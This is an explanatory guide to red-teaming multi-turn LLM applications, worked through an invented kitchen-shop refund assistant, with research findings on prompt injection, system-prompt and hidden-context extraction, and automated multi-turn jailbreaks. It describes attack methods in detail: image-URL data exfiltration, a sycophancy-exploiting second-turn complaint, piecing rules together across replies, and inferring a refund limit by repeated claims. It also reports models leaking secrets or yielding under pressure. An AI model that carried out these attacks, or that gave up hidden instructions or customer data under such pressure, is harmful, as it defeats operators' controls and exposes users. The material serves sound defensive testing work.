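# Red-teaming multi-turn LLM applications across every input and output boundary

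## What an LLM application contains and where text enters and leaves it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and generates a continuation, one fragment at a time. An LLM application, such as a customer-service or coding assistant, is the product a developer builds around the model. It includes written instructions, a store of documents, tools the model can call, a memory, filters, and the page or app where people type. The model has no access to customers, files or money except through the application.

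Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A red team tries to make an LLM application disclose what its developer wanted to keep secret or do what the developer wanted to forbid, mostly using ordinary language. Practitioners disagree about whether to test single messages, conversations, or the whole application with its tools and documents. They also disagree about what should protect the application once an attack has got past the model. Answering either question requires knowing which text reaches the model, who wrote it, and where the model's output goes.

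### A refund assistant

In an invented example, an online shop that sells kitchen goods runs an assistant that handles refunds. Its developer has written a system prompt, which is the instructions that an application places ahead of the user's messages and normally does not show to the user. The prompt has twelve rules. Most are routine, such as answering in the customer's language, keeping to orders and returns, and apologising for late parcels. Rule 7 sets a refund ceiling of $200, above which the assistant must pass the case to a member of staff. Rule 11 contains a discount code that the assistant may offer to a customer whose parcel came late.

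The assistant can also search a policy library, which holds the shop's returns policies, including some written for staff only. An order-lookup tool takes an order number and returns the order's record. A refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and pays a refund of that amount. A memory keeps short notes on each customer between visits. Customers can attach photographs of damaged goods. In this first version, the refund ceiling exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, so the refund tool pays whatever amount it receives.

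### How one request comes together

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. The model never receives that sentence alone. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, list the ingredients of a model's input as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. The refund assistant's code stacks them up roughly as follows:

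1. the system prompt with its twelve rules
2. descriptions of the two tools: what each is for and which arguments it takes
3. notes from memory, for instance that this customer returned a toaster in March
4. the conversation so far
5. the passages in the policy library that a search ranks closest to her message
6. her message

The model cannot open the order database itself, so it responds to this bundle with a short piece of structured text that names the order-lookup tool and the number 4471. The application's code runs the lookup, adds the order record to the bundle and sends it to the model again. This time the model's output names the refund tool, the order number and $38. The code issues the refund, adds the confirmation to the bundle and sends it a third time. The model then produces the sentence that the customer sees.

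That exchange is a turn, which consists of one user message and the application's reply, however many requests to the model it took. A session is a series of turns that share a conversation history. The model retains nothing between requests; the assistant appears to remember the kettle because the application sends the earlier turns again with each new message. A session therefore ends when the application stops sending that history. The developer decides when that happens, such as when the user closes the window, is inactive for an hour or logs in again. In the refund assistant, the memory notes remain after the session ends.

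All this reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. Developers label the pieces "system" or "user", and the companies that make models train them to give system text more weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and training gives the model a strong tendency to favor system text without guaranteeing that it will.

Respan (2026), a company that sells testing software for LLM applications, compares this with older kinds of software. A database can accept a query's command separately from the values that fill it in, so it treats a command typed into a form's name field as a name. A browser can similarly separate markup from text. A model's input has no such enforced boundary. Respan takes this point from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), which released its latest list of the ten main risks for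 LLM applications on August 3, 2026. If a passage in the policy library ended with an order to approve every refund, the model would have only its training and the surrounding words to judge whether the shop meant it.

### Where text comes in

A boundary is any point where text or other data enters or leaves the model or the application. The chat window is the most obvious boundary, but it supplies only a small part of what the model receives.

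| Input boundary | In the refund assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The customer's typed messages | A customer asks for the hidden rules, or argues the assistant out of following them |
| Uploaded files and images | Photographs of damaged goods | A picture carries written instructions that staff would overlook and the model picks up |
| Retrieved pages | Passages from the policy library | Anyone who can edit a page can address the model; the search can also bring up a staff-only passage |
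| Tool results | Order records, including the free-text delivery note | Words that a customer typed weeks ago arrive looking like the shop's own data |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | One planted instruction returns in every later session |
| Other agents | None yet; a courier firm's claims assistant would be one | An agent that an attacker has already manipulated passes the manipulation on |

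Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that OWASP's top-ranked entry, prompt injection, now covers attacks hidden in images or audio. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the new list, points out that an injection in the chat normally lasts as long as the session, whereas one that reaches persistent memory or a document library affects every later interaction that draws on that store. A stored injection can therefore harm people other than the one who planted it. In the refund assistant, each customer has separate notes, which limits the damage from a planted note, but a planted page in the policy library would reach every customer.

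Retrieval can also fail without any hidden instructions. Many document libraries choose passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Respan notes that when several clients' documents share one store, a search for one client can return another's material. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP's project, adds that login checks may not stop an attacker from working out some of what other customers' documents contain.

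A filter on the chat window doesn't check text that enters by other routes. Nayan and colleagues built a detector that reads the user's messages before they reach the model, and they state that attacks delivered only through retrieved documents or tools are outside its scope. That restriction is fair for a research paper, but a team that deployed such a detector would still have to account for five other kinds of input.

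### Where text goes out

The reply on the screen is the output that most people would think to check. The refund assistant has several more.

| Output boundary | In the refund assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed text | The reply to the customer | The reply gives away a rule or another customer's details, or invents a policy |
| Rendered links and images | Tracking links, product pictures | The browser fetches an address that has private data written into it |
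| Tool arguments | An order number, a refund amount | A wrong number opens a stranger's order; a wrong amount pays out money |
| Database writes | The refund ledger, memory notes | A false entry outlives the conversation |
| Logs | Transcripts, tool calls, error reports | Hidden rules and personal data pile up where more people can read them |
| Messages to other agents | None yet; a claim sent to the courier's assistant | Data passes to a party with different permissions |

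The leak in the row on links and images happens without a click. Many chat pages display an image as soon as the model's text contains an image address, which requires the browser to request that address from the server hosting it. An attacker who can influence the reply may get the model to produce an address on the attacker's own server with part of the conversation added to the end. The browser's request then sends that text to the attacker, while the customer sees a broken image or nothing. According to Invicti, the 2026 list explicitly counts page renderers that fetch outside resources in this way as a channel for taking data out.

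OWASP's category for sensitive information disclosure covers even more channels. In Respan's paraphrase, these include tool arguments, logs, telemetry (usage data that software reports to its operator) and reasoning traces (the intermediate working that some models write before they answer). They also include properties that an outsider can measure without seeing any forbidden text, such as how long a response takes or how many tokens it contains. A tester who looks only at the displayed reply could pass the refund assistant even though its error reports send the discount code to an outside supplier.

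Some failures at these boundaries can happen without an attacker. If the model misreads an order record and produces a refund of $380 where $38 was due, the tool pays $380. Several outputs also come back as inputs. A note the model writes to memory today is part of its input next month, and a comment it writes into the order record returns with the next lookup. Listing each boundary separately will therefore miss routes that run through two or three of them.

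OWASP has separate lists for LLM applications and agents. Help Net Security quotes OWASP's project leads as saying that the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and that the agent list applies once the model has tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The refund assistant has two tools and a memory, so it falls under the agent list, though it looks like a chat box to its customers. Respan reports that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP advises people to read both.

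### What an attacker may be after

Nayan and colleagues distinguish four objectives that are easily confused. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the application's instructions, as when text in a photograph leads the shop's assistant to approve a refund that its rules forbid. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get round restrictions on behaviour or safety, as when a customer induces the assistant to write threats. System-prompt extraction is an attempt to obtain the hidden instructions, in this case the ceiling and the discount code. Privacy leakage is broader and may involve personal information, such as another customer's address, or the model's training data.

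Nayan and colleagues note that injection and jailbreak techniques can make extraction easier, but that success at one objective does not establish success at another. For example, a tester who gets the refund assistant to write a threat has not yet shown that it will reveal the discount code.

OWASP defines its categories differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives its definition of prompt injection as input from a malicious actor or a legitimate user that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. By that definition, most successful jailbreaks and extractions would also count as injections, as would some accidents. The next category on the list, sensitive information disclosure, is defined by its result, which is that confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data gets out through an unauthorised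 channel. Two competent teams could therefore classify the same event differently, and a figure for "prompt injections" means little unless the reader knows whose definition was used.

The same caution applies to the attack success rate, the number that most tests report. This is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose testers hold 20 sessions of ten turns each with the refund assistant, and the ceiling leaks once in each of five sessions. The rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, if each session counts as an attempt, and 5 in 200, or 2.5%, if each turn does. A single attacker who held all 20 sessions would learn the ceiling.

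The measured result also depends on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Nayan and colleagues placed their detector between two automated attack programs and several models. The leakage rate was at most 0.01 when they counted only exact matches with the protected prompt, but it reached 0.09 on some models under the looser test of a substring match. Both figures are correct, but readers would judge the risk differently depending on which one they saw.

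### Hidden context

System-prompt extraction is an older term for an attack that now targets all hidden context, meaning everything the application gives the model that the developer does not intend the user to see. In the refund assistant, this includes the twelve rules, the descriptions of the two tools, the staff-only passages from the policy library and any internal fields in an order record.

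OWASP's 2025 list had an entry called "System Prompt Leakage". Help Net Security reports that the August 2026 list broadened the entry and renamed it "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti, its number also changed from LLM07 to LLM08. LLM07 now stands for misinformation, so a finding filed under that code needs to name the list's year.

The older entry, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, contains an example close to the shop's. A bank chatbot's system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan amount of $10,000, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn these figures can use them to get around the limits. The entry already treated the prompt's wording as less important than what developers put in the prompt or rely on the model to enforce. The 2026 change extends this thinking to the rest of the bundle. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*,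 by the developer security training company SecureFlag, describes a case that the old title would have covered poorly. An attacker extracts the tool descriptions without obtaining a password or bypassing a rule, but now knows which tools exist and which arguments they take, and can target them in the next attempt.

The severity of an exposure depends on what is exposed. SecureFlag's scale runs from informational, where the context holds no secrets or security-relevant logic, to critical, where it holds credentials or the application relies on secrecy to control who may do what. The least sensitive item in the refund assistant's context is the rule about apologising for late parcels, which is of no use to an attacker. The discount code is much more sensitive because anyone who reads it can spend it. The ceiling falls between them as information, because a dishonest customer who learns it knows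 how large a false claim can be before a person reviews it. It becomes more serious because the refund tool has no limit of its own.

An assistant can expose its instructions without reciting them. As Respan paraphrases it, the 2026 entry covers extraction, inference and reconstruction. Nayan and colleagues count recovered text as a leak whether it is verbatim, nearly verbatim or only equivalent in meaning, and whether it took one query or several. OWASP's 2025 entry notes that even if the exact wording stays hidden, people who use an application and watch the results will almost certainly work out many of its guardrails. For example, a customer who claims $150, then $190, then $210, and notices that only the last request goes to a member of staff, can infer that the ceiling is between $190 and $210 without seeing rule 7.

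## How hidden instructions are pieced together over several turns

The customer narrowed the refund ceiling to between $190 and $210 with three messages, and no reply quoted rule 7. Extra turns can help an attacker through repetition, pressure and accumulation. Repetition means asking again, which can work because replies vary and one may include what the others left out. Pressure means using earlier turns to change how the model answers later ones. Accumulation means combining partial answers that would be of little use separately. One attack can use all three, but a tester who sends the same message in 20 fresh sessions measures only repetition.

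### Repetition

A model normally chooses each fragment of its reply partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal on one occasion and a disclosure on the next. Suppose a certain message gets the refund assistant to disclose its discount code 5% of the time. If the tries are independent, all 20 of them fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

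1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of success. If the developer cuts the rate to 1%, the attacker needs 299 tries, which a script can still make easily unless the application limits how often one person can ask.

The formula fails when the tries are not independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 shops, where five assistants always disclose the code and the other 95 never do. Twenty tries then succeed at 5% of the shops, the same as one try. If instead half the assistants leak the code 10% of the time and the rest never do, 20 tries succeed at 44% of the shops. Both cases have the same average as the independent one, so a red team can tell the three apart only by trying the same target repeatedly.

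An attacker can repeat an attempt by opening a new session for each try, which also removes earlier refusals from the model's input. Within one session, those refusals stay in the history, so earlier tries influence later ones.

A published success rate may depend heavily on how long the attacker kept trying. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn jailbreaks under the same limits on turns, retries, calls to the target model and starting strategies. Some methods lost much of their advantage under these tighter limits, and the researchers concluded that the success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. They also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could work about as well as more elaborate ways of inventing new ones. The attacks were meant to elicit harmful content rather than hidden instructions,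 but retries raise the chance of success in the same way for both.

### Pressure

Under pressure, the chance of success itself changes from turn to turn. If p₁ is the chance at the first turn, p₂ the chance at the second given what has already passed, and so on, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T).

An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each of four turns has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure makes the next attempt more likely to work, so that the rates are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the overall chance is 59%. If a suspicious question makes the model more likely to refuse later ones, the rates might instead fall from 5% to 2%, 1% and zero, and the overall chance would be 8%.

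Model behaviour shifts over a conversation even when nobody is attacking. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing a function, querying a database or solving a school arithmetic problem. They split each one into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the same pieces were put into a single message, models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

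Splitting an instruction over several turns hurt the models' consistency more than their best performance. Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times per model and setting, and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower in conversation than with a full instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. In a smaller experiment with two models, the effect appeared even when the instruction was split over only two turns. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum didn't eliminate the effect.

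Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* reports that the work won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The team has since repeated the tests on newer models, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a drop of up to 33% for those models, a modest improvement. Both rounds measured task performance, so they don't show that models leak more as a conversation goes on. Given these results, though, a model's reply to an opening message is a weak guide to its reply to the same request at turn five. The wider spread between runs may also help an attacker who can retry, since one unusual reply is enough.

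One reason for the decline is that models commit to an answer early and then rely on it, which an attacker can exploit. Zhang and colleagues describe how a model may become less likely to refuse after it accepts part of an attacker's framing or writes intermediate text. In the refund assistant, a reply that explains one rule stays in the history, and the attacker can present the next request as a follow-up.

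Models differ widely in how readily they give way to pressure from users. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied how models respond when users try to correct them during conversations about solvable and unsolvable maths questions. Some models resisted almost completely, even when the correction was appropriate, and others were easy to manipulate. Changing the model behind an application may therefore change how the application responds to pressure, even if the system prompt stays the same.

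### The 2024 study of a second turn

Systematic work on prompt leakage over several turns began with Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*. They built a question-answering assistant whose hidden context held task instructions and two retrieved documents, and ran it on ten models with material from news, finance, law and medicine. In the first message, the attacker combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text. In the second, the attacker repeated the request and complained that the model had overlooked an earlier instruction. The second message was designed to exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user, in this case by backing down when the user says it has made a mistake.

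The average attack success rate rose from 17.7% on the first message to 86.2% on the second. GPT-4's rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, so a test of only the first message would have made it look nearly immune. Gemini's rate rose the least, from 28.7% to 43.2%.

Agarwal and colleagues varied the parts of the attack in a smaller sample, which lets us examine how much of the rise came from asking twice.

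| First message | Second message | Success on the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Complaint only | 21.0% |
| Question only | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request again | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and request | 86.5% |

In the third row, both requests came from the same set of wordings. The first succeeded 17.3% of the time and the second 47.2%. Independent attempts should have succeeded at about the same rate, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the first message also included an ordinary question, which the models that leaked nothing often just answered, while the second contained only the attack.

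Adding the complaint brought the rate to 86.5%. The gap between the second and fourth rows indicates that the complaint worked far better when there was an earlier request the model could have overlooked. But adding the complaint lowered success against Claude 2.1 from 78%, when the attacker simply asked again, to 71%, and against Gemini from 53% to 43%.

An automatic judge produced these rates by comparing each reply with the hidden text. When the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, they found that the judge had missed no leaks, but only 64% of the leaks it flagged on the first turn were real, compared with 96% on the second. False alarms without misses inflate a count, so the true first-turn rate was probably below 17.7% and the rise somewhat steeper than reported. The researchers, however, suggest that the judge probably underestimates leakage.

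Agarwal's study shows little about accumulation because the judge scored each reply separately. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research, distinguishes static evaluation, where the test fixes the conversation in advance, from interactive evaluation, where the model's reply affects what comes next. Agarwal's two-message attack is closer to static evaluation because the second message did not depend on what the first reply contained. It therefore could not represent an adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt in response to earlier replies and refusals.

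Agarwal and colleagues also tested seven defences that need no access to the model's internals:

- adding worked examples to the prompt
- telling the model to keep the prompt's contents secret
- putting the instructions and the user's message in separate turns
- repeating instructions after the user's message
- marking the parts of the prompt with tags
- requiring replies in a fixed data format
- having a second model rewrite the user's message

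The seven closed models started with a second-turn leak rate of 82.2%. The secrecy instruction reduced that rate the most, by 50.2 percentage points. Rewriting nearly eliminated first-turn leaks but cut the second-turn rate by only 32.4 points, since a message that consists entirely of an attack can still be an attack after rewriting. Tags made leakage slightly worse. With the secrecy instruction, the three open models' rate rose by 4.6 points.

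With all seven defences together, the attack still succeeded 5.3% of the time on the closed models and 59.8% on the open ones. The defences stopped the leakage on some closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, but left gaps in others, so the 5.3% average is misleading in the way described earlier. Putting it into the formula for repetition would give a 66% chance that at least one of 20 conversations succeeds, but that figure would be unreliable. On Phi-3-mini, a small open model that the researchers tested separately, the combined defences cut the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 0.2%. Training the model on more than 1,300 examples of refusing such requests did almost nothing by itself.

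All ten models date from March 2024 or earlier, so 86.2% is not an estimate for an application built today. In *Just Ask* (2026), 33 of 41 newer targets disclosed their instructions after a single request, and the other eight took several turns. Models in the GPT family were the most resistant and took at least four turns; one difficult target took 11. A single-message test would have found the weakness in most of these targets but missed it in the eight hardest.

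### Accumulation

Suppose a customer asks the refund assistant six ordinary questions, and each reply paraphrases two of its twelve rules.

| Turn | What the customer asks about | Rules in the reply | Different rules held so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the assistant can help with | 1 and 2 | 2 (17%) |
| 2 | A late parcel | 3 and 4 | 4 (33%) |
| 3 | A cracked bowl | 5 and 6 | 6 (50%) |
| 4 | Why a friend's refund took longer | 6 and 7 | 7 (58%) |
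| 5 | Returning an opened set of pans | 8 and 9 | 9 (75%) |
| 6 | Returning a gift without a receipt | 9 and 10 | 10 (83%) |

The shop's filter blocks any reply that contains half or more of the system prompt. No reply contains more than two of the twelve rules (17%), so the filter never blocks one. But the customer now has ten of the rules (83%). Recovering hidden context by combining several replies, none of which discloses all of it, is called reconstruction.

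Lowering the filter's threshold to 15% would block all six replies, but it would also block a helpful answer to any customer who needed to know two rules. A good employee would give out much of what the assistant disclosed. The reply about the friend's refund is more problematic because it explains that claims above $200 go to a member of staff, yet it looks as innocent as the others.

An adaptive attacker learns more by choosing the questions and moving on from subjects that have produced nothing new. If each reply had revealed two rules at random, six replies would have yielded about eight different rules on average, and reaching ten would have taken about ten replies. The two repeated rules are also somewhat useful, because the attacker has no copy of the prompt to check against, and agreement between two answers makes it less likely that the model invented the rule. This evidence is weak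 within one session, where the model can repeat its earlier reply.

### Rules inferred from behaviour

After the customer's $190 claim was approved and the $210 claim was referred, 20 whole-dollar refund ceilings were still possible. Each further claim can halve that range, so five more are enough to find the exact ceiling. In general, searching N possible limits this way takes about log₂ N claims, or ten for a ceiling anywhere up to $1,000. An attacker who assumes that shops set round-number limits could confirm a $200 ceiling with just two claims, for $200 and $201.

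A filter that checks replies for the prompt's wording cannot stop a customer from working out the limit in rule 7, because a reply such as "Your refund is on its way" doesn't repeat any of the rule's words. The shop can make the limit harder to find by capping the number of claims per customer, but as long as the assistant applies the rule consistently, its decisions reveal where the limit lies.

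*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) formally defines this sort of accumulation for assistants that draw private conclusions about a user from several tools. The conclusion must be sensitive, and it must be supported by some set of two or more observations but not by any single one. The approximate ceiling fits this definition because the approved claim alone gives no upper limit and the referred claim alone gives no useful lower limit, but together they narrow the ceiling to a $20 range.

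The ten paraphrased rules don't fit that definition, because each rule appeared in full in at least one reply. The customer collected them without having to infer anything. This matters when reading the evidence, because most experiments on accumulation concern inference.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several AI agents separate tables, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking those numbers to purchases. An attacking agent questioned each one and tried to combine the answers into a private fact, such as who was monitoring a possible heart condition. When the defending agents only reasoned about each query before answering, the attacker succeeded in over 60% of the sensitive cases. The attacker already had the correct plan for combining the tables, so this figure approximates an upper limit for one that must first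 discover which pieces fit together.

Patil and colleagues also tested defenders that shared a record of the attacker's queries and could each veto an answer. These defenders blocked 86–90% of the sensitive queries, compared with 31–39% for two of the three models when each agent reasoned alone. This suggests that an agent can judge a question better when it knows what the same person has already asked elsewhere.

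In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) looked for cases in which someone observing a group of cooperating agents could infer a protected value that the observed material never disclosed. They examined 179,098 instances and pairs, covering single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents' views, and confirmed none. They also tested whether the value could be detected from the agents' behaviour. They found a faint signal at turn five, but it came from the way they had generated the conversations.

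The two experiments differ in what the attacker could do. Patil's attacker chose its questions, and the researchers had built every case so that the pieces fitted together. Ogundoyin and Ikram's observer only watched agents work, and the agents' actions didn't have to depend on the protected values. A refund ceiling, by contrast, determines which claims the assistant pays. The null result counts against a general claim that long conversations leak secrets. But because neither experiment tested system prompts, it has little bearing on an attacker who probes a rule by triggering it.

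In Ogundoyin and Ikram's data, 188 of the 311 first disclosures in messages, logs and other agent-written output came in the second or third turn, and only 69 came between the tenth and the twentieth. A conversation that is twice as long may therefore not leak twice as much. The kind of question mattered more than the length: agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm something, and in no more than 2.7% of turns of any other kind. But these conversations followed scripted types of turn, and no attacker sought out whatever was still missing. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* describes tests in which such an attacker probed, over many turns, agents that had strict privacy instructions. The tests revealed risks that existing single-turn defences did not deter.

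### Scoring a reconstruction

A red team that has permission to see the system prompt can compare it with what it extracted, but similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning. Suppose rule 7 reads "Pass refunds above $200 to a member of staff." The reply "Never pass refunds above $200 to a member of staff" repeats most of the rule's words but reverses its meaning. Another reply, "For anything over two hundred dollars, a colleague has to decide", states the rule correctly in different words.

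| Measure | What it checks | The opposite rule | The correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the reply is identical to the rule | No match | No match |
| Substring match | Whether the rule appears unbroken inside the reply | Match | No match |
| ROUGE-L recall | The share of the rule's words that the reply contains in the same order | 100% | 11% |
| Semantic similarity | How close the two texts' embeddings are | Probably high | Probably high |

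Exact match misses a leak if the model changes or adds a word. Substring match tolerates additions but misses paraphrases and can miss translations. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, ignoring gaps. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the original. Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak when ROUGE-L recall reached 0.90, but a correct paraphrase would score far below that.

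Semantic similarity is meant to recognise paraphrases, but it can also confuse a rule with its opposite. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction that tells an agent to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse every step scores 84.0 on ROUGE-L, while a faithful rewording in a different layout scores 27.3. BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, also rates the false version higher, at 96.7 against 86.5.

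Li and colleagues therefore add two tests that do not depend only on resemblance. One runs the extracted prompt on ordinary questions and compares the answers with those of the real application. The other measures how much the extracted prompt helps a further attack, which they call adversarial utility. If an attacker's dishonest claims to the refund assistant succeed 10% of the time without knowing the ten rules and 30% of the time with them, the adversarial utility is 20 percentage points.

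That last test is useful because some rules are more valuable than others. The customer in the example reconstructed 83% of the prompt but missed rule 11, which contains the discount code. Someone who obtained only rule 11 would have just 8% of the prompt but could use the code. A team should therefore report which items leaked as well as how many.

Recall also doesn't account for rules that the model made up. If the attacker's notes contain the ten real rules and five invented ones, recall is still 83%, but only two thirds of the notes are true. Nayan and colleagues also warn defenders that a reduction in measured leakage doesn't prove that no prompt information got out.

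The team has to apply whichever measure it chooses to the replies together as well as singly. For the refund assistant, it would mark which rules each reply states or implies and keep a running list without duplicates. That list reaches a 50% threshold at turn three, although no single reply comes close. The list should also cover every session that one person could have held. If the same customer spread the six questions over three sessions of two turns each, the separate totals would be 33%, 25% and 25%, but the customer would still learn ten rules. A live detector has a harder task because it must recognise that those sessions belong together.

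Pooling replies creates its own errors, because a judge looking for connections between them tends to report false ones. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiment, the automatic judge reported 550 reconstructions, and human auditors rejected all of them. In 60 of these, a single agent's view already contained the protected value word for word. A tester who thinks several replies together gave away a secret should first check whether one reply contained it all, since a filter on single replies might have caught it.

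## Single-prompt tests and conversation tests compared

A red team that can send 2,000 messages to the refund assistant could send each in a fresh session or hold 200 ten-turn conversations. Separate messages cover more wordings and subjects, while conversations show what happens when someone continues after the first reply. Published comparisons often change several things besides the number of turns, so if attacks succeed more often in conversations, the extra turns may not be the reason.

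### The case for single prompts

Single-prompt tests are cheaper to run than conversation tests. *M2S* (2025) describes single prompts as fast to run at scale, whereas conversations led by human experts take time and money. Automated conversations also cost more per message, because the application resends the earlier turns each time. If every turn adds 300 tokens, a ten-turn conversation puts 16,500 tokens of dialogue through the model, compared with 3,000 for ten separate messages.

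The saving lets developers run more tests and so measure failure rates more precisely. Suppose 3% of attempts get the refund assistant to disclose its discount code. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points with 2,000 independent prompts and about 2.4 with 200 conversations. A developer who rewrites rule 7 and sees the rate rise from 3% to 5% could be fairly confident that the change is real with 2,000 prompts, but not with 200 conversations.

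Failures are also easier to diagnose with single-prompt tests. When one message extracts the code, the developer can delete a sentence from the message and rerun it to see whether that sentence mattered. In a conversation, editing the second message changes the second reply and everything after it. A fixed list of prompts also gives every version of the application the same test.

A single direct request is enough to produce many leaks, including most of those in *Just Ask*. A team that has never tried one would learn more from an afternoon of testing single prompts than from planning elaborate conversations.

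### The case for conversations

A customer who gets a refusal can send another message, so a one-prompt test cannot show whether the application gives in under pressure. It also misses information that accumulates across replies if it scores each reply separately. The shop's customer got most of the rules by asking six ordinary questions, and each reply would have passed on its own.

A tester can recover some of that by sending the six questions in separate sessions and pooling the replies, but only if the tester already knows which questions to ask. Useful follow-up questions often depend on an unexpected detail in an earlier answer, such as a mention of staff approval.

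Zhang and colleagues point out that many safety mechanisms work best when harmful intent is explicit and confined to one turn. An attacker can spread that intent over several messages that each look harmless. In some tests in *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, prompts that seemed benign alone succeeded as part of a dialogue.

Amy Chang, who heads AI threat research at Cisco, goes further, arguing in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that single-turn scores describe scenarios that attackers don't use. That is hard to accept given the results of *Just Ask*, where one request was often enough. But she is right on the narrower point that a good score on first messages is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who sends a second message.

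### How an automated attacker holds a conversation

Human testers can hold only so many conversations, so red teams often use one model to attack another. Zhang and colleagues break existing methods into a common loop, which would work on the refund assistant as follows:

1. The tester gives an attacker model a goal, such as learning the refund ceiling, and a limit on turns and retries.
2. The attacker model writes a message.
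3. The refund assistant replies, with the conversation so far in its input.
4. A judge scores the reply against the goal.
5. A controller uses the score to decide whether to continue, rewrite the last message, return to an earlier point, start again or stop.

Some attackers plan all their messages before the conversation begins, while adaptive attackers write each message after reading the last reply. When Zhang and colleagues limited five methods to ten interactions and required three judges to agree, the two adaptive methods succeeded against GPT-4o 67.3% and 59.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% to 44.7% for the other three. The methods differed in other ways too, but replacing the strongest method's message writer with those of the other methods also reduced its success substantially.

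PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, supplies the parts of this loop as separate components, so a tester can change the target or the judge without rewriting the attack. Its version of Crescendo, a method that escalates gradually, can backtrack when the target refuses. In Scenario, an open-source testing framework from LangWatch, the developer connects the application to a simulated user, and a judge checks the conversation against the developer's criteria. If the connection runs through the refund assistant's real code, the test includes its tools and document search as well as the model.

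A testing program that controls the conversation history can backtrack by deleting a refusal and trying another message from the same point. A customer can do this only if the chat page has an edit or regenerate button, or by starting a new session and repeating the earlier turns. A test that backtracks freely may therefore give the attacker an ability they wouldn't have in the real application.

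### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The largest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (May 2026). They tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations.

The table shows nine of the models. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error for the conversation rate, calculated from about 97 conversations per model.

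| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | ±6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | ±9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | ±10 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | ±9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | ±9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | ±9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | ±8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | ±6 |
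| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | ±5 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off have almost identical rates on single prompts. In conversation, Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off has the highest.

The margins use the usual approximation, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent trials. Conley and Chang count each attack as a trial, about 466 per model, which gives margins less than half as wide. But each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks, which may succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective number of trials would be 97. The right margin is probably between those for 97 and 466 trials.

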